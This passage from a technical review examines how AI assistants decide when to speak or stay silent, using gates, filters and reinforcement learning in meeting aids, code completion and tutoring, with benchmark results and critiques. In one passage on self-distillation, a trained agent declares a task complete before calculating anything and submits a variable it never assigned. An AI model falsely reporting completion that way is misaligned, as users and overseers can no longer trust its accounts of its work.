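| Single decoder, gate at layer 6 | 0.802 | 0.293 | 0.267 | 0.75 |
| Single decoder, gate at layer 10 | 0.816 | 0.291 | 0.276 | 1.01 |
| 1B gate, 1B generator | 0.800 | 0.262 | 0.239 | 1.32 |
| 1B gate, 8B generator | 0.800 | 0.255 | 0.232 | 2.55 |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number. Two training runs of nominally the same gate differed by 0.007, so the gate at layer 6 was level with the separate gate. The gate at layer 10 looks better here, but this result comes from a single run. Earlier in training, the three-run average at layer 10 was level with the separate gate, and the average at layer 6 was slightly below it.

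The single decoder met more needs than the 1B pair almost entirely because its hints were better. With a perfect gate, the layer-6 version would have scored 0.330, compared with 0.297 for the 1B pair, and the real gates lowered the two systems' scores by nearly the same amount. Shared training may explain the better hints, but the systems also had different training schedules, so the comparison does not isolate its effect.

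The single decoder's gate also had access to the wearer's profile, which the separate gate lacked. To test whether this mattered, Talukder and Haque retrained a separate gate with the profile in its input. Its F1 rose from 0.793 to 0.798, too little to rule out chance. The layer-10 gate still scored 0.018 higher than the retrained gate, and they estimate that access to the profile explained only about a quarter of its original lead. At layer 6, the remaining lead was too small to distinguish from zero.

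This is a split design in the sense used here, although the paper calls it joint. The gate has its own output, its own training objective and a threshold that an engineer can change without retraining. The two decisions share a network, and the result suggests that they can do so without loss. The paper does not test whether the model would have done as well by learning to write a silent token instead.

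The single decoder beat both the 1B pair and the system with the 8B generator on exact match, but people rated its hints about as useful as the 1B pair's and roughly 0.4 points less useful than the 8B system's on a five-point scale. The raters saw every hint at a moment when one was due, so their ratings reflect only the wording. The evidence is thin, because there were only 1,144 ratings, most of them from one person, and the researchers stopped collecting them early after looking at some of the results.

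If the ratings are right, they support keeping two models when the generator is large. An 8B model that decides three-eighths of the way through still does about three times as much computation at each silent pause as a 1B gate. In Talukder and Haque's tests, adding a gate made the system 4.4 times faster than running the generator at every pause when the generator was an 8B model, but only 1.4 times faster when it was a 1B model.

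### A separate step that makes an assistant quieter

Task guidance is harder because the assistant must follow a video as well as a conversation. Zhao and colleagues' system uses one 35B model for every job that needs a model, and it separates the decision to speak from the content of the message through the steps around that model. The model describes what the camera shows, and these descriptions update a record of the task. The model then judges which step the learner has reached and whether the learner has made a mistake or is stuck.

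Ordinary program code checks these judgements against fixed conditions. A correction, for example, requires two judgements in a row that the learner has made a mistake that matters. The code keeps a list of the evidence it has already acted on, and drops a planned remark if the evidence for it disappears or the moment passes. The model phrases a sentence for the learner only after a condition has been met.

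Zhao and colleagues ran an *ablation*, a test that removes or replaces one part of a system. They replaced these conditions with a direct decision, in which the same model read the same evidence every two seconds and produced either a remark or nothing. The table gives results for unprompted remarks. Precision is the share of remarks that matched something the human instructor had said and came in time to be useful. *Timely correctness* is the average score, from 0 to 1, over all necessary interventions. An intervention that was missing, wrong or outside the useful period scores 0.

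| | Recipe tasks: separate step | Recipe tasks: direct decision | Instructor-led tasks: separate step | Instructor-led tasks: direct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remarks per minute | 1.3 | 14.8 | 1.6 | 16.9 |
| Precision | 7.2% | 2.0% | 17.1% | 4.9% |
| Timely correctness | 0.046 | 0.119 | 0.062 | 0.171 |
| Repeated remarks | 9.5% | 61.9% | 8.9% | 68.4% |

The separate step made the assistant far less irritating but also made it miss more of what mattered. On the recipe tasks, the direct version made about 0.30 useful remarks and 14.5 useless ones per minute, and the separate step reduced these to about 0.10 and 1.2. Each extra useful remark from the direct version therefore came with about 65 extra useless ones. By the act-or-wait threshold, the direct version is better only if missing a useful remark does at least 65 times as much harm as making a useless one. That might be true near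 a hot stove but is hard to believe of ordinary cooking.

Zhao and colleagues kept the model, video descriptions, task record and judgements about progress the same. But they changed the conditions for speaking, the list of used evidence, the method of wording remarks and the schedule of decisions together, and they say the test does not isolate any single rule. The list may account for much of the difference. The evaluation's general rules kept a system's own remarks out of its later context, so the direct version may have repeated itself partly because it had no record of them. Chen and colleagues' gate also opened far more often when it had no record of earlier hints. A direct decision with a good memory and a stricter threshold might recover much of the lost precision, but Zhao and colleagues did not test one.

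A less strict separation worked better for replies to the learner. The model first labelled what the learner had said, for instance as a question or thinking aloud, and then, if the label indicated that a reply was needed, gave one in the same output. Compared with deciding directly whether to reply, this reduced responses to remarks that needed none from 43% to 24% on the recipe tasks. Timely correctness was practically unchanged, at 0.209 compared with 0.210. Like a refusal token, the label makes the decision explicit without a second model.

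Better timing would help a lot, but it would not be enough. Zhao and colleagues prompted two other systems to speak exactly when each intervention was needed and silenced them the rest of the time. Precision rose from 8% to 35% for JoyAI-VL-Interaction and from 15% to 29% for Gemini 3.8 Live. Most remarks were still wrong or too late, whereas the human instructors' precision was above 83%.

### Giving people time to correct themselves

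Sometimes an assistant's best reason to stay silent is that someone else is about to speak. *Jarvis* (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a spoken assistant for meetings about a shared document. After each turn, a language model checks whether the group has misstated or failed to recall something that the document can settle. A separate check determines whether the participants have corrected the problem themselves. The assistant intervenes only if the problem appears in two checks and nobody has resolved it. A generator then writes an answer, which must cite a sentence in the document.

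In synthetic discussions of 180 research papers, the assistant stayed silent 97% of the time after a participant corrected a false claim. Oh and colleagues then removed the waiting period and the check for corrections, but left the detector and the generator unchanged. Without them, the assistant stayed silent in only 16% of these cases, and in 80% it spoke before the participants had finished correcting themselves. This is strong evidence for the waiting rule, though a single model trained to wait might learn the same behaviour.

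Waiting also caused the assistant to miss some false claims. It failed to respond to 166 of the 720 that nobody corrected. According to the logs, the detector missed the problem in 64 of these cases, and in another 44 the gate never opened because it was waiting for a second sign of the problem. Engineers can use these records to decide whether to improve the detector or shorten the wait, which would be much harder with a model that only produced a silent token.

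### Showing the decision to the user

A system can place a person between the gate and the generator. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in PARE, a simulated phone on which an assistant watches a user work. In *observe* mode, the assistant can read information from the apps, wait, or propose a task, but it can't change anything. After proposing a task, it waits for confirmation and enters *execute* mode only if the user accepts. In that mode, it can use all the functions of the apps.

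The researchers tested seven models on 143 tasks, with GPT-5-mini playing the user. These are results for four of them:

| Model | Turns with a proposal | Proposals accepted | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 12.8% | 78.2% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 70.2% | 37.4% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 20.5% | 63.7% | 18.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.2% | 17.6% | 3.0% |

The separate stages make failures easier to locate. The simulated user accepted most of Qwen's proposals, so Qwen's low completion rate probably reflects trouble carrying them out. Gemma proposed tasks about as rarely as Claude but usually at the wrong time. After 75% of its proposals, the simulated user went to look for more information before accepting or refusing. Waiting until the user had read the relevant email, for example, would have given a proposal a better chance of acceptance. Speaking rarely is therefore a poor sign,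 on its own, of good judgement about when to speak.

The results do not show that separating the modes improved performance. The same model ran both modes in every test, and Nathani and colleagues did not compare the arrangement with a single agent. They suggest pairing a small observer on the phone with a larger model for execution, but they did not test this. All the models are now at least a year old, so the completion rates are weak evidence of how current assistants perform. The design does guarantee that a misjudged proposal changes nothing unless the user accepts it.

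SpotMe, the browser assistant in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, helps people explore a public data dashboard and gives them finer control over how much it intervenes. Every 15 seconds, GPT-5.4 reviews the last 30 seconds of screen activity, speech and mouse movements and chooses one of three levels: stay silent, ask whether the user wants help, or assist directly. The user can set the highest level allowed, and separate code enforces that limit. An audit panel lists the assistant's interventions and some of the moments when it chose to stay silent, with reasons for each.

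Sixteen people tried the assistant for about 90 minutes each. When they chose a final setting, seven allowed direct assistance, four wanted the assistant to ask first, two wanted it silent unless they asked for help, and three said it depended on the situation. One of the seven who allowed direct assistance said they would switch to being asked first if the interruptions became too frequent.

Participants also treated permission to watch as separate from permission to speak. Nine people let SpotMe keep using the screen, their speech and their mouse activity, but four of them limited it to asking or staying silent. One wanted it to follow everything silently so that it would already have the context when they asked for help. People could not express that preference through a single control for how "proactive" the assistant should be.

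Three people had thought that the assistant's silence was a delay, or that it was waiting for a question, until the audit panel showed them that it had considered speaking and decided against it. All 16 said that seeing these decisions helped them understand the system, though they didn't always agree with them, and some thought that the assistant should have spoken. Five could see which actions SpotMe had noticed but not how it had got from those actions to a conclusion such as "the user is confused". The panel couldn't show them this because it gave an account written for the user, not a record of the model's internal computation.

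SpotMe makes the gate visible without giving it a separate model, which suggests that much of the benefit to users comes from exposing and limiting the decision to speak. The study can't show how long these preferences last. All participants used the assistant on a researcher's computer and saw the audit panel before choosing a setting.

Asking for permission to speak also delays the assistant. In live meetings with 23 people, Oh and colleagues' assistant either spoke at the next opening or raised a virtual hand and waited for permission. Ten participants preferred the raised hand, five preferred direct speech and eight said it depended. The median wait for permission was 6.5 seconds, but a tenth of the waits lasted over 50 seconds, and nine planned remarks expired because nobody gave permission within a minute.

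## Learning restraint from reward: a separate filter or one policy

Most gates for live conversation learn from examples of when to speak. An assistant can also learn restraint through reinforcement learning, from the consequences of its own actions. If every intervention carries a penalty, the assistant gets the most reward by intervening only when the benefit exceeds the penalty. An engineer can train a single *policy* (a rule for choosing actions) that also decides when to intervene, or add a separate gate to filter interventions.

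### A price on every act

Mguni, Sootla and colleagues (2022), in *Timing is Everything*, introduced a method called LICRA that trains two policies together. The acting policy chooses what to do, and the switching policy is the gate. Training repeats this loop:

1. The acting policy proposes an action for the current state.
2. The switching policy chooses to act or to wait.
3. If it chooses to act, the system carries out the proposal and receives the reward minus the price of acting. Otherwise, the system does nothing and receives whatever reward follows from waiting.
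4. The system saves every step as training data for the switching policy, but saves only the steps on which it acted for the acting policy.
5. Both policies update from their saved steps.

LICRA uses two separate policies, but both are trained to maximize the same total reward. The paper describes the switching policy as observing the proposed action, but in the pseudocode it observes only the state. With only the state, the switching policy can learn not to act in situations where proposals tend to be poor, but it can't reject an individual poor proposal.

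The best policy compares two quantities in each state:

value of acting = reward − price + γ × expected value of the next state

value of waiting = reward for doing nothing + γ × expected value of the next state

Here γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The next state depends on the choice, and the value of that state includes any chance to act later. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to cross a grid and is penalised for each move, but wind pushes it towards the goal for the first two steps. The best plan is to wait for two steps and then make a single jump.

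Mguni and colleagues proved that a simple version of LICRA converges to the best combination of timing and actions, under standard assumptions. The proof does not show that two policies are better than one, since an ordinary agent with a "do nothing" action can achieve the same best result. The claimed advantage is faster learning, because a gate only has to choose between two options, while an agent that chooses an acceleration from a continuous range has to find exactly zero in every state where it should wait.

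In one experiment, based on a classic investment problem, the agent had 75 steps. At each step it could move 10% of its risky holdings into a safe asset, move 10% of its safe holdings into the risky one, or do nothing. Each move cost 1, and the agent received a reward for its portfolio at the end. Over 20 training runs, LICRA averaged a final score of 26.40, compared with 19.60 for an ordinary agent trained with the same algorithm, PPO. The comparison is fairly clean because "do nothing" was one of only three options. But LICRA had additional networks, and the ordinary agent might have caught up with more training.

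In a driving test, the agent had to stop a car inside a target zone on a road 500 units long. LICRA outperformed PPO by a wide margin when the zone was 50 units long, and the margin shrank as the zone grew. This suggests that a separate gate helps most when few situations call for action, as is true for most assistants.

LICRA can also work with a fixed number of actions. It adds the number remaining to the state, so the policies can learn to save actions for later. A flat limit of one suggestion a minute, like Gumbo's, doesn't let a system save suggestions for later.

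### Filters for code suggestions

Code completion is a much larger test of learned restraint. The editor shows a suggestion in grey, and the programmer presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing. Each of the programmer's choices can serve as a reward or as a training label for a gate.

An early version of GitHub Copilot used a small, separate filter to decide whether to make a suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025), a post from the company behind the Cursor code editor, describes this filter, which Parth Thakkar found in 2022. It was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Its 11 features included the programming language, the last characters before the cursor and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot skipped the suggestion if the score was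 below 0.15.

Jackson and colleagues guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. If they are right and the score was well calibrated, the threshold implies that a wanted suggestion helped about 5.7 times (0.85/0.15) as much as an unwanted one hurt.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, derived a threshold from the programmer's time. Let V be the time needed to check a suggestion, L the delay while waiting for it, W the time needed to write the code by hand and E the time needed to edit an accepted suggestion. If the programmer accepts with probability p, showing the suggestion saves p(W − E) − V − L on average. The system should therefore show it only when

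**p > (V + L) / (W − E)**

If checking takes 3 seconds, writing 20 and editing 5, with no delay, the threshold is 0.2. A one-second delay raises it to 0.27. The team could hardly predict even the checking time, so they instead estimated p and chose thresholds that hid as many suggestions as possible while keeping the share of hidden suggestions that programmers would have rejected above a set level.

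Their system is a *cascade* of two gates. When the programmer pauses, the first gate estimates p from the code and the recent session. For example, a programmer who has rejected the last 30 suggestions will probably reject the next. If the estimate is close enough to 0 or 1, the system decides immediately whether to show a suggestion, and it never generates one that this gate decides to hide. Otherwise, the system generates the suggestion and a second gate examines it.

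The second gate, which had access to the suggestion, had an AUROC of 0.795, compared with 0.631 for a model without that access. It still lacked some useful information about the programmer. In separate data from 21 programmers who had labelled what they were doing at each moment, adding those labels raised the accuracy of predicting acceptance from 62% to 84%.

Mozannar and colleagues evaluated the cascade on about 168,000 suggestions that Copilot had shown to 535 programmers at Microsoft. The cascade could hide 25.3% of the suggestions. Programmers had rejected 94.7% of those, compared with 77.5% of all suggestions in the test data. It could also avoid generating 12.9% of the suggestions. A stricter version that generated every suggestion first could hide 52.9%, of which programmers had rejected 91.3%.

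| Per 100 original suggestions | No filter | Cascade | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 100 | 74.7 | 47.1 |
| Accepted | 22.5 | 21.2 | 17.9 |
| Not accepted | 77.5 | 53.5 | 29.2 |
| Accept rate | 22.5% | 28% | 38% |

The last three rows follow from the paper's figures. The paper gives an accept rate of 45.6% for the stricter filter and calls it a likely overestimate, because the formula subtracts too few of the accepted suggestions that the filter would hide. The cascade removes about 18 unwanted suggestions for each wanted one it loses. Moving from the cascade to the stricter filter removes only about seven more unwanted suggestions for each additional wanted one lost.

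This evaluation was retrospective. The programmers had seen every suggestion, so the logs can't show how they would have behaved if some had been missing.

de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026), in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, tested filters on live users of JetBrains code editors. A *trigger* decided whether to generate a suggestion, and a *filter* decided whether to show it. Both were sets of small decision trees that used records of activity in the editor, such as typing speed. The table shows the percentage change when each component was on.

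| | Filter, Java | Filter, Python | Filter, Kotlin | Trigger, Kotlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept rate | +46.5 | +32.9 | +47.6 | +2.7 |
| Cancel rate | −36.7 | −15.5* | −35.0* | −4.5 |
| Share of code written by completion | −9.6* | −14.0* | −13.9* | −2.4 |

The changes marked with an asterisk were not statistically significant. The filter tests had only 62 to 151 users per group, while the trigger test had over 1,700 and used a filter in both groups. The filters also included fixed rules, such as removing code that would not compile. Even so, the results follow the pattern in Mozannar and colleagues' data, where programmers accept a larger share of suggestions but probably get less code from them overall.

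The trigger test also shows why retrospective results can mislead. De Moor and colleagues set the trigger to block about 20% of requests, but the number of suggestions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. People who saw fewer suggestions worked differently, which created more occasions for the system to make one.

### Cursor's case for one policy

Cursor's completion model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson and colleagues considered a separate filter workable but chose to train Tab itself to show fewer bad suggestions. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

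0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward for a suggestion is positive exactly when p, its chance of acceptance, is above 25%, so the rewards build the usual threshold for acting into the policy. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and for the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

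Cursor trains the model with *policy gradient*, a reinforcement learning method that requires data from the current version of the model. After each update, Cursor therefore has to release the new version and collect users' responses to its suggestions, which it does throughout the day. Each round of release and data collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The team used one policy mainly because Tab already had a detailed internal representation of the code. A filter with 11 features has almost none of that information. This is a good argument against a crude filter, but it doesn't rule out a split design. An engineer could attach a small gate to the completion model's internal activity, as Talukder and Haque did for conversational hints.

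A stronger argument is that reward can improve the suggestions themselves. A filter can only remove a suggestion the programmer would reject, but a trained policy can replace it with one the programmer wants.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), assuming they had as many opportunities. A perfect filter that hid 21% of the old model's suggestions could have raised the accept rate by at most about 27% (1/0.79 ≈ 1.27). The new model slightly exceeded that limit, so it probably left out bad suggestions and also wrote some that programmers were more likely to accept.

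But Cursor compared the new model only with the old model, not with the old model plus a good filter. A filter that used the old model's internal representation might have achieved most of the same gain.

### What acceptance leaves out

Accept rate is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. A programmer may accept a suggestion and then delete most of it, or reject one after taking a useful idea from it. A system can raise its accept rate by staying silent whenever the programmer faces a difficult problem.

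Short suggestions have an advantage too, because the first line of a solution is more likely to be right than the whole solution. Mozannar and colleagues trained a model to predict acceptance, then used it to score every possible opening of the correct solutions to 164 programming problems. When the prompt already included at least one line of the solution, the highest-scoring opening ended within the first fifth of the text for over 60 problems. For at least 40, it was a single token. All these suggestions were correct, so a system that maximised acceptance would often have withheld useful code. Cursor's adjustment for size may reduce this problem.

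Microsoft's CodeAI and VS Code teams found a similar difference with live users in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026). They replaced two Copilot models with one and initially left the editor's settings unchanged. The number of accepted suggestions did not change significantly, but the amount of accepted code still in place after 30 seconds fell by 13%.

### Copilot in 2026

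The current Copilot model decides whether to suggest an edit and writes the edit in the same response, which is empty if it has no suggestion. It replaced separate models for completing code at the cursor, editing nearby lines and editing code further away.

Training still treats the two decisions differently. The Microsoft teams found that deciding whether to edit has a different decision boundary from judging whether an edit is good, so they used separate criteria to select examples with and without edits. In the first stage of training, 45% of the examples called for no edit.

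For reinforcement learning, the teams then used another language model as a judge, whereas Cursor had used live acceptances. If the correct response was no edit, any edit scored 0 and staying silent scored 1. If the reference answer contained an edit but the model stayed silent, a separate judge scored that choice from 0 to 1. Silence needed 0.5 to pass, while an edit needed 0.8. They report that judging silence leniently in ambiguous cases led to models that did better with real users.

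The editor sometimes repeated a suggestion in a different form after the programmer had ignored it. Adding a rule outside the model to prevent this, with the model itself unchanged, also reduced dismissed suggestions per user by 22.4%, with no significant change in accepted suggestions or retained code. Suggestions took about 4% longer to appear.

Without this and three other changes to the editor, the new model increased dismissals by 12.2% compared with the models it replaced. With them, it reduced dismissals by 10.1%, though this was not statistically significant after correcting for the 12 measures tested. Copilot therefore puts an external gate around a joint model, and the gate seems to account for much of the reduction in unwanted suggestions.

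### Changing the system later

An engineer can raise a filter's threshold from 15% to 25% immediately, without changing the generator. To raise the threshold in Cursor's example from 25% to 40%, the team would change the rewards to 0.6 and −0.4 and retrain the model on new user responses. Abstention training has the same drawback.

Programmers want different amounts of help. GitHub reported in *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* (2025) that some found its editing model made suggestions too often, while others wanted more of them. A filter could use a different threshold for each person. The Microsoft teams are adding preferred suggestion frequency as an input to the unified model, which could make a single policy adjustable without retraining. They will need to test whether the model follows the setting, since a similar instruction had little effect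 on Moon's small models.

A filter is also easier to audit. It scores every suggestion, including those it hides, and an engineer can check the scores' calibration against what programmers accept. With a logistic regression on 11 features, the engineer can also calculate how much each feature added to the score. JetBrains's trees use hundreds of features, so their scores are easy to check but harder to explain. Cursor's policy has no explicit estimate of acceptance, though Jackson and colleagues presume that the model learns to form one internally during training.

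Retraining is difficult in both designs. A filter prevents its developers from learning how programmers would have responded to the suggestions it hides. JetBrains therefore has to switch off its gates to collect unbiased data, which makes the product worse for the users involved and keeps the filter's training set small. Cursor collects new data during normal use, but its users are always trying out models that are still in training.

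Retraining a joint model can also change the suggestions themselves. When Microsoft first removed Copilot's separate completion model and used the editing model for completions without further training, the number of accepted suggestions fell by 22%. A new filter can hide the wrong suggestions, but it doesn't change the wording of those it shows.

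## Tutors that must choose between helping and waiting

It rarely matters whether a programmer or an assistant first thought of a good piece of code, but in tutoring even a correct and welcome hint can do harm if the student was about to find the step alone. Education researchers call this the *assistance dilemma*. *Extending the Hint Factory for the assistance dilemma* (Maniktala, Isvik and colleagues, 2020) describes how help saves time and frustration but can lead to shallow learning, while withholding it encourages students to learn by themselves but may leave them stuck. A tutor's gate therefore has to predict what the student would do without help.

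### Watching a student reason

INT-BENCH, the benchmark in *AI Assistants Overassist*, tests this prediction. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, plays the student and writes out its reasoning on 1,500 problems, split equally among mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. Another model, the teacher, reads the reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, it decides yes or no on whether to intervene and, if yes, writes a message. The teacher can intervene only once, and the student then continues from that point with the message in its context.

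The four models that played the teacher intervened in 90% of episodes, on average after 18% of the student's reasoning. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B intervened on 98% and 100% of the problems that the student would have solved alone. In a further test on code debugging, GPT-5.2 still intervened after the first piece when it read 300 characters at a time instead of 50. Telling it to "only intervene if truly necessary" made no difference either.

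In a second condition, the teachers received the student's complete reasoning, its final answer and a verdict on whether that answer was correct, then decided whether to intervene and at what point. The intervention rate fell to 54% overall and to under 3% on problems the student had solved. Since the student failed 57% of the problems unaided, the teachers must have intervened on more than 90% of the failures and on almost nothing else, so they were in effect following the verdict.

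The teachers had a reference solution in both conditions, so the improvement came from information about the student. The architecture didn't change, since one model made both decisions each time. A separate gate that read only the first 50 characters would have had the same problem.

Any teacher could get some of the missing information by waiting. In mathematics, without the verdict, Gemini 3 Flash intervened on only 13% of the problems the student would have solved. It intervened on 37% of problems overall, which implies that it intervened on about 94% of those the student would have failed. On average, it read almost half of the student's reasoning before intervening. It did much worse on code debugging, where it intervened on 74% of the problems the student would have solved.

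### Right answers and learning

Without the verdict, 25.5% of interventions turned a wrong answer into a right one and 5.4% did the reverse, a net gain of 20 correct answers per 100 interventions. With the verdict, the net gain was 30, and only 1.2% of interventions turned a right answer into a wrong one. But the teachers intervened less often with the verdict, so it probably didn't increase the number of problems solved. The net gain per 100 problems was about 18 without the verdict and 16 with it, assuming that the 23% of verdict-based interventions the researchers had to exclude would have worked as well as the rest.

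The researchers also tested whether help on one problem carried over to a related one. Including the assisted episode in the student model's prompt changed the model's accuracy by −2 points in mathematics, −4 in code and +4 on brain teasers, but none of these changes was reliable. The results are weak evidence about human learning, because the student model was never retrained and only had an extra example to read.

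The tutor's messages often left the student little to work out. On code debugging, the student did better when it had to answer immediately after the message (a net gain of 24 per 100 interventions) than when it could continue reasoning (a net gain of 17), probably because it could copy the solution from the message.

Fifty people played the teacher on 30 of the brain teasers. Without the verdict, they intervened in 74% of episodes, on average about three-quarters of the way through the reasoning. The models intervened in 94% of episodes on the same teasers, about a quarter of the way through. The models' messages revealed the full solution 14% of the time, compared with 5% for people.

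People are an imperfect standard, since more than half of these participants had never taught. They also intervened in 40% of the episodes where they knew the student's answer was right, while the models always stayed silent in such episodes. A third of the participants' messages in those episodes praised or confirmed the answer, and others pointed out a faulty step in reaching it. Treating every comment on a correct answer as over-intervention would therefore count some good teaching as a mistake.

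### Making silence an explicit choice

INT-BENCH required an explicit yes or no before each message, and the models still intervened too often. Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2026) found the same problem in *MetaCLASS*, a benchmark in which a model picks one of 11 coaching moves, such as asking about the student's plan, suggesting a different approach or "no intervention". "No intervention" was the right choice on 41.7% of turns, but the four largest models chose it only 6.6% of the time, even though their prompt said it should account for roughly 35–50% of moves.

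None of the nine models chose the right move on more than 39.5% of turns overall, and a tutor that never spoke would have scored higher than all of them. The scoring is strict because each turn in the dialogues, which GPT-5.1 wrote, has only one accepted move, although a real tutor might have several reasonable options. Even so, the results suggest that giving a model a separate place to record its decision is not enough to make it hold back.

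### Labels made with the answer in view

*DICE* (Pal, Ji and Srihari, 2026) attributes over-intervention to the way developers make training data. In one example, a student calculates a printing bill as $250, but the correct total is $270 with sales tax. An annotator who has the answer can immediately see that the tax is missing and writes a remark saying so. A tutor without the answer would first have to calculate the total or ask how the student got $250. If developers train a model on the annotator's remarks, it may learn to make confident corrections without having the information that justified them.

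Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, found a similar effect in agents that complete tasks using software. They trained a model to imitate how it behaved when its prompt included extra task instructions. Without those instructions, the trained agent kept the quick, decisive style but not the substance. In one case it called the wrong function, declared the task complete before calculating anything and submitted a variable it had never assigned. In the worst case, the training left the agent less capable than the original model. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such methods, calls the problem an *imitation gap* and ranks the final answer as the riskiest kind of extra information to give the model being imitated.

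I expect a subtler effect for a gate that only chooses an action. Suppose several student replies look alike to the tutor, but half are right and half are wrong. An annotator who has the answer labels the right ones "accept" and the wrong ones "correct the error". A gate trained on these labels can learn that the chance of an error is 50%, but it never learns the sensible response to that uncertainty, which is to ask the student to explain. GPT-5 labelled Pal and colleagues' data with the answer in its prompt, and only 2.2% of the labels are "ask for justification".

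Their own evidence for the diagnosis is weaker. They compared labels for existing tutoring dialogues with labels for isolated steps and found that the interventions prescribed in the dialogues were less useful. But GPT-5 had the answer when it labelled both sets, so the comparison can't show what would happen without the answer.

DICE also does not learn to decide without the answer, because its gate receives the reference solution during both training and use. This removes the mismatch between annotator and tutor. It is reasonable for homework with an answer key, but it leaves open how a tutor should decide when there isn't one.

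### How DICE chooses an action

DICE makes the decision before it writes any text. Its gate is a Qwen2.5-7B model fine-tuned to choose one of six actions after each student reply:

| Action | When to use it | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accept and advance | The student has completed the step | 39.2% |
| Arithmetic repair | The method is right but the calculation is wrong | 19.6% |
| Handle question | The student has asked something | 19.0% |
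| Refocus | The student has skipped the step or drifted from it | 10.6% |
| Conceptual hint | The student has misunderstood an idea | 9.3% |
| Ask for justification | The reasoning is missing or weak | 2.2% |

"Accept" is not complete silence, because the tutor briefly acknowledges the reply and moves on. Pal and colleagues treat it as the decision not to intervene and measure every other action against it. For a situation x and an action a, the *Intervention Value* is

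**IV(x, a) = expected progress after a − expected progress after accepting**

This is the difference between the value of acting and the value of silence in Horvitz's rule, with value measured by the student's progress. To estimate it, the researchers write a standard message for each action and have a simulated student reply to it several times. A judge model scores each reply 1 for helpful progress, 0.5 for partial progress and 0 for none.

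Suppose a student correctly works out that there are 12 trees with five apples each, but then writes 12 × 5 = 70. If the tutor asks the student to check the multiplication, four simulated replies score 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, for an average of 0.625. If the tutor chooses "accept" instead, four replies score 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, for an average of 0.25. The Intervention Value of the repair is 0.625 − 0.25 = 0.375. If the student had written 60 and would have gone on correctly either way, the two averages would be about the same and the value of a repair would be close to zero.

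By this measure, nearly half of the interventions in the observed tutoring data had no benefit or did harm. But the measure covers only the student's next reply. A message that gave away the answer could score well, and the score doesn't drop if help makes the student dependent on it.

Training begins with an ordinary gate fitted to all the labels. A second gate, π, then learns from the same labels with different weights. Its loss is

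**−(1/N) Σ wᵢ log π(aᵢ | xᵢ) + β × (average divergence from the first gate)**

The weight wᵢ is 1 if the label is "accept". For any other action, wᵢ is the Intervention Value, or zero if that value is negative. The second term keeps the new gate close to the first one, because simulated students and judges make mistakes.

These weights favour acceptance. Suppose the gate cannot distinguish between ten replies, of which six have the label "arithmetic repair", each with a value of 0.375, and four have the label "accept". The total weight is 2.25 for the repairs and 4 for the acceptances. Ignoring the second term, the gate learns a repair probability of 2.25/6.25, or 36%. It will usually accept, although most of the labels called for a repair and the repairs were useful. The loss therefore makes the gate intervene less often, but the gate's probabilities no longer match how often each action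 was appropriate.

An additional penalty applies when the system is in use. DICE chooses the action with the highest value of

**log π(a | x) − λ × 1[a is not "accept"]**

so it intervenes only if the most probable intervention is at least e^λ times as probable as accepting. With λ = 0.25, that ratio is 1.28. If the gate gives repair a probability of 0.45 and acceptance 0.40, the ratio is 1.125 and DICE accepts. If repair rises to 0.55, the ratio is 1.375 and DICE intervenes. Only then does a separate Qwen2.5-7B model write the message, with the chosen action in its prompt.

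Another version adds up the probabilities of all five interventions and acts if the total exceeds a threshold. In validation tests, the student solved 85% of the problems with a threshold of 0.8. At 0.5, the tutor intervened about 7.5 times per problem, out of a maximum of eight, and the student solved only 12%. Well-calibrated probabilities would not behave like this, since the gate often gave "accept" the highest probability of any action. The system scores each action by the average log-probability of the tokens in its name, which probably makes the six actions' probabilities too similar. As with refusal tokens, an engineer has to find the threshold by trial.

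### Fewer interruptions, but not fewer false acceptances

Pal and colleagues tested DICE with a simulated student, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which solved 23% of the problems without help. Each test covered one problem and allowed up to eight turns. *Over-intervention* means responding to a correct answer with anything other than acceptance, and *false acceptance* means accepting a wrong answer.

| Tutor | Problems solved | Over-intervention | False acceptance |
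|---|---|---|---|
| Model prompted to ask Socratic questions | 76.2% | 48.6% | 39.1% |
| SocraticLM, trained on Socratic dialogues | 70.0% | 19.0% | 54.6% |
| Model trained on MathDial dialogues | 55.0% | 67.3% | 13.3% |
| DICE, most probable action | 79.7% | 2.0% | 36.9% |
| DICE with the penalty | 77.3% | 0.8% | 38.6% |
| DICE with the threshold | 78.7% | 0.2% | 33.5% |

DICE almost eliminated needless interventions and solved slightly more problems than the prompted model. But its false acceptance rate was still about a third or more, not much better than the prompted model's. Pal and colleagues define this rate as a share of all turns, including those on which the student was right, so DICE must have accepted an even larger share of the wrong answers. The gate made these errors even though its input included the correct answer, so giving a gate the relevant information does not guarantee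 that it will use it.

On labelled examples held back from training, the gate missed at most 5% of interventions. The simulated student's replies may have been harder to judge than those examples. A low false acceptance rate is also not enough, because the MathDial tutor achieved one largely by questioning students who were already right.

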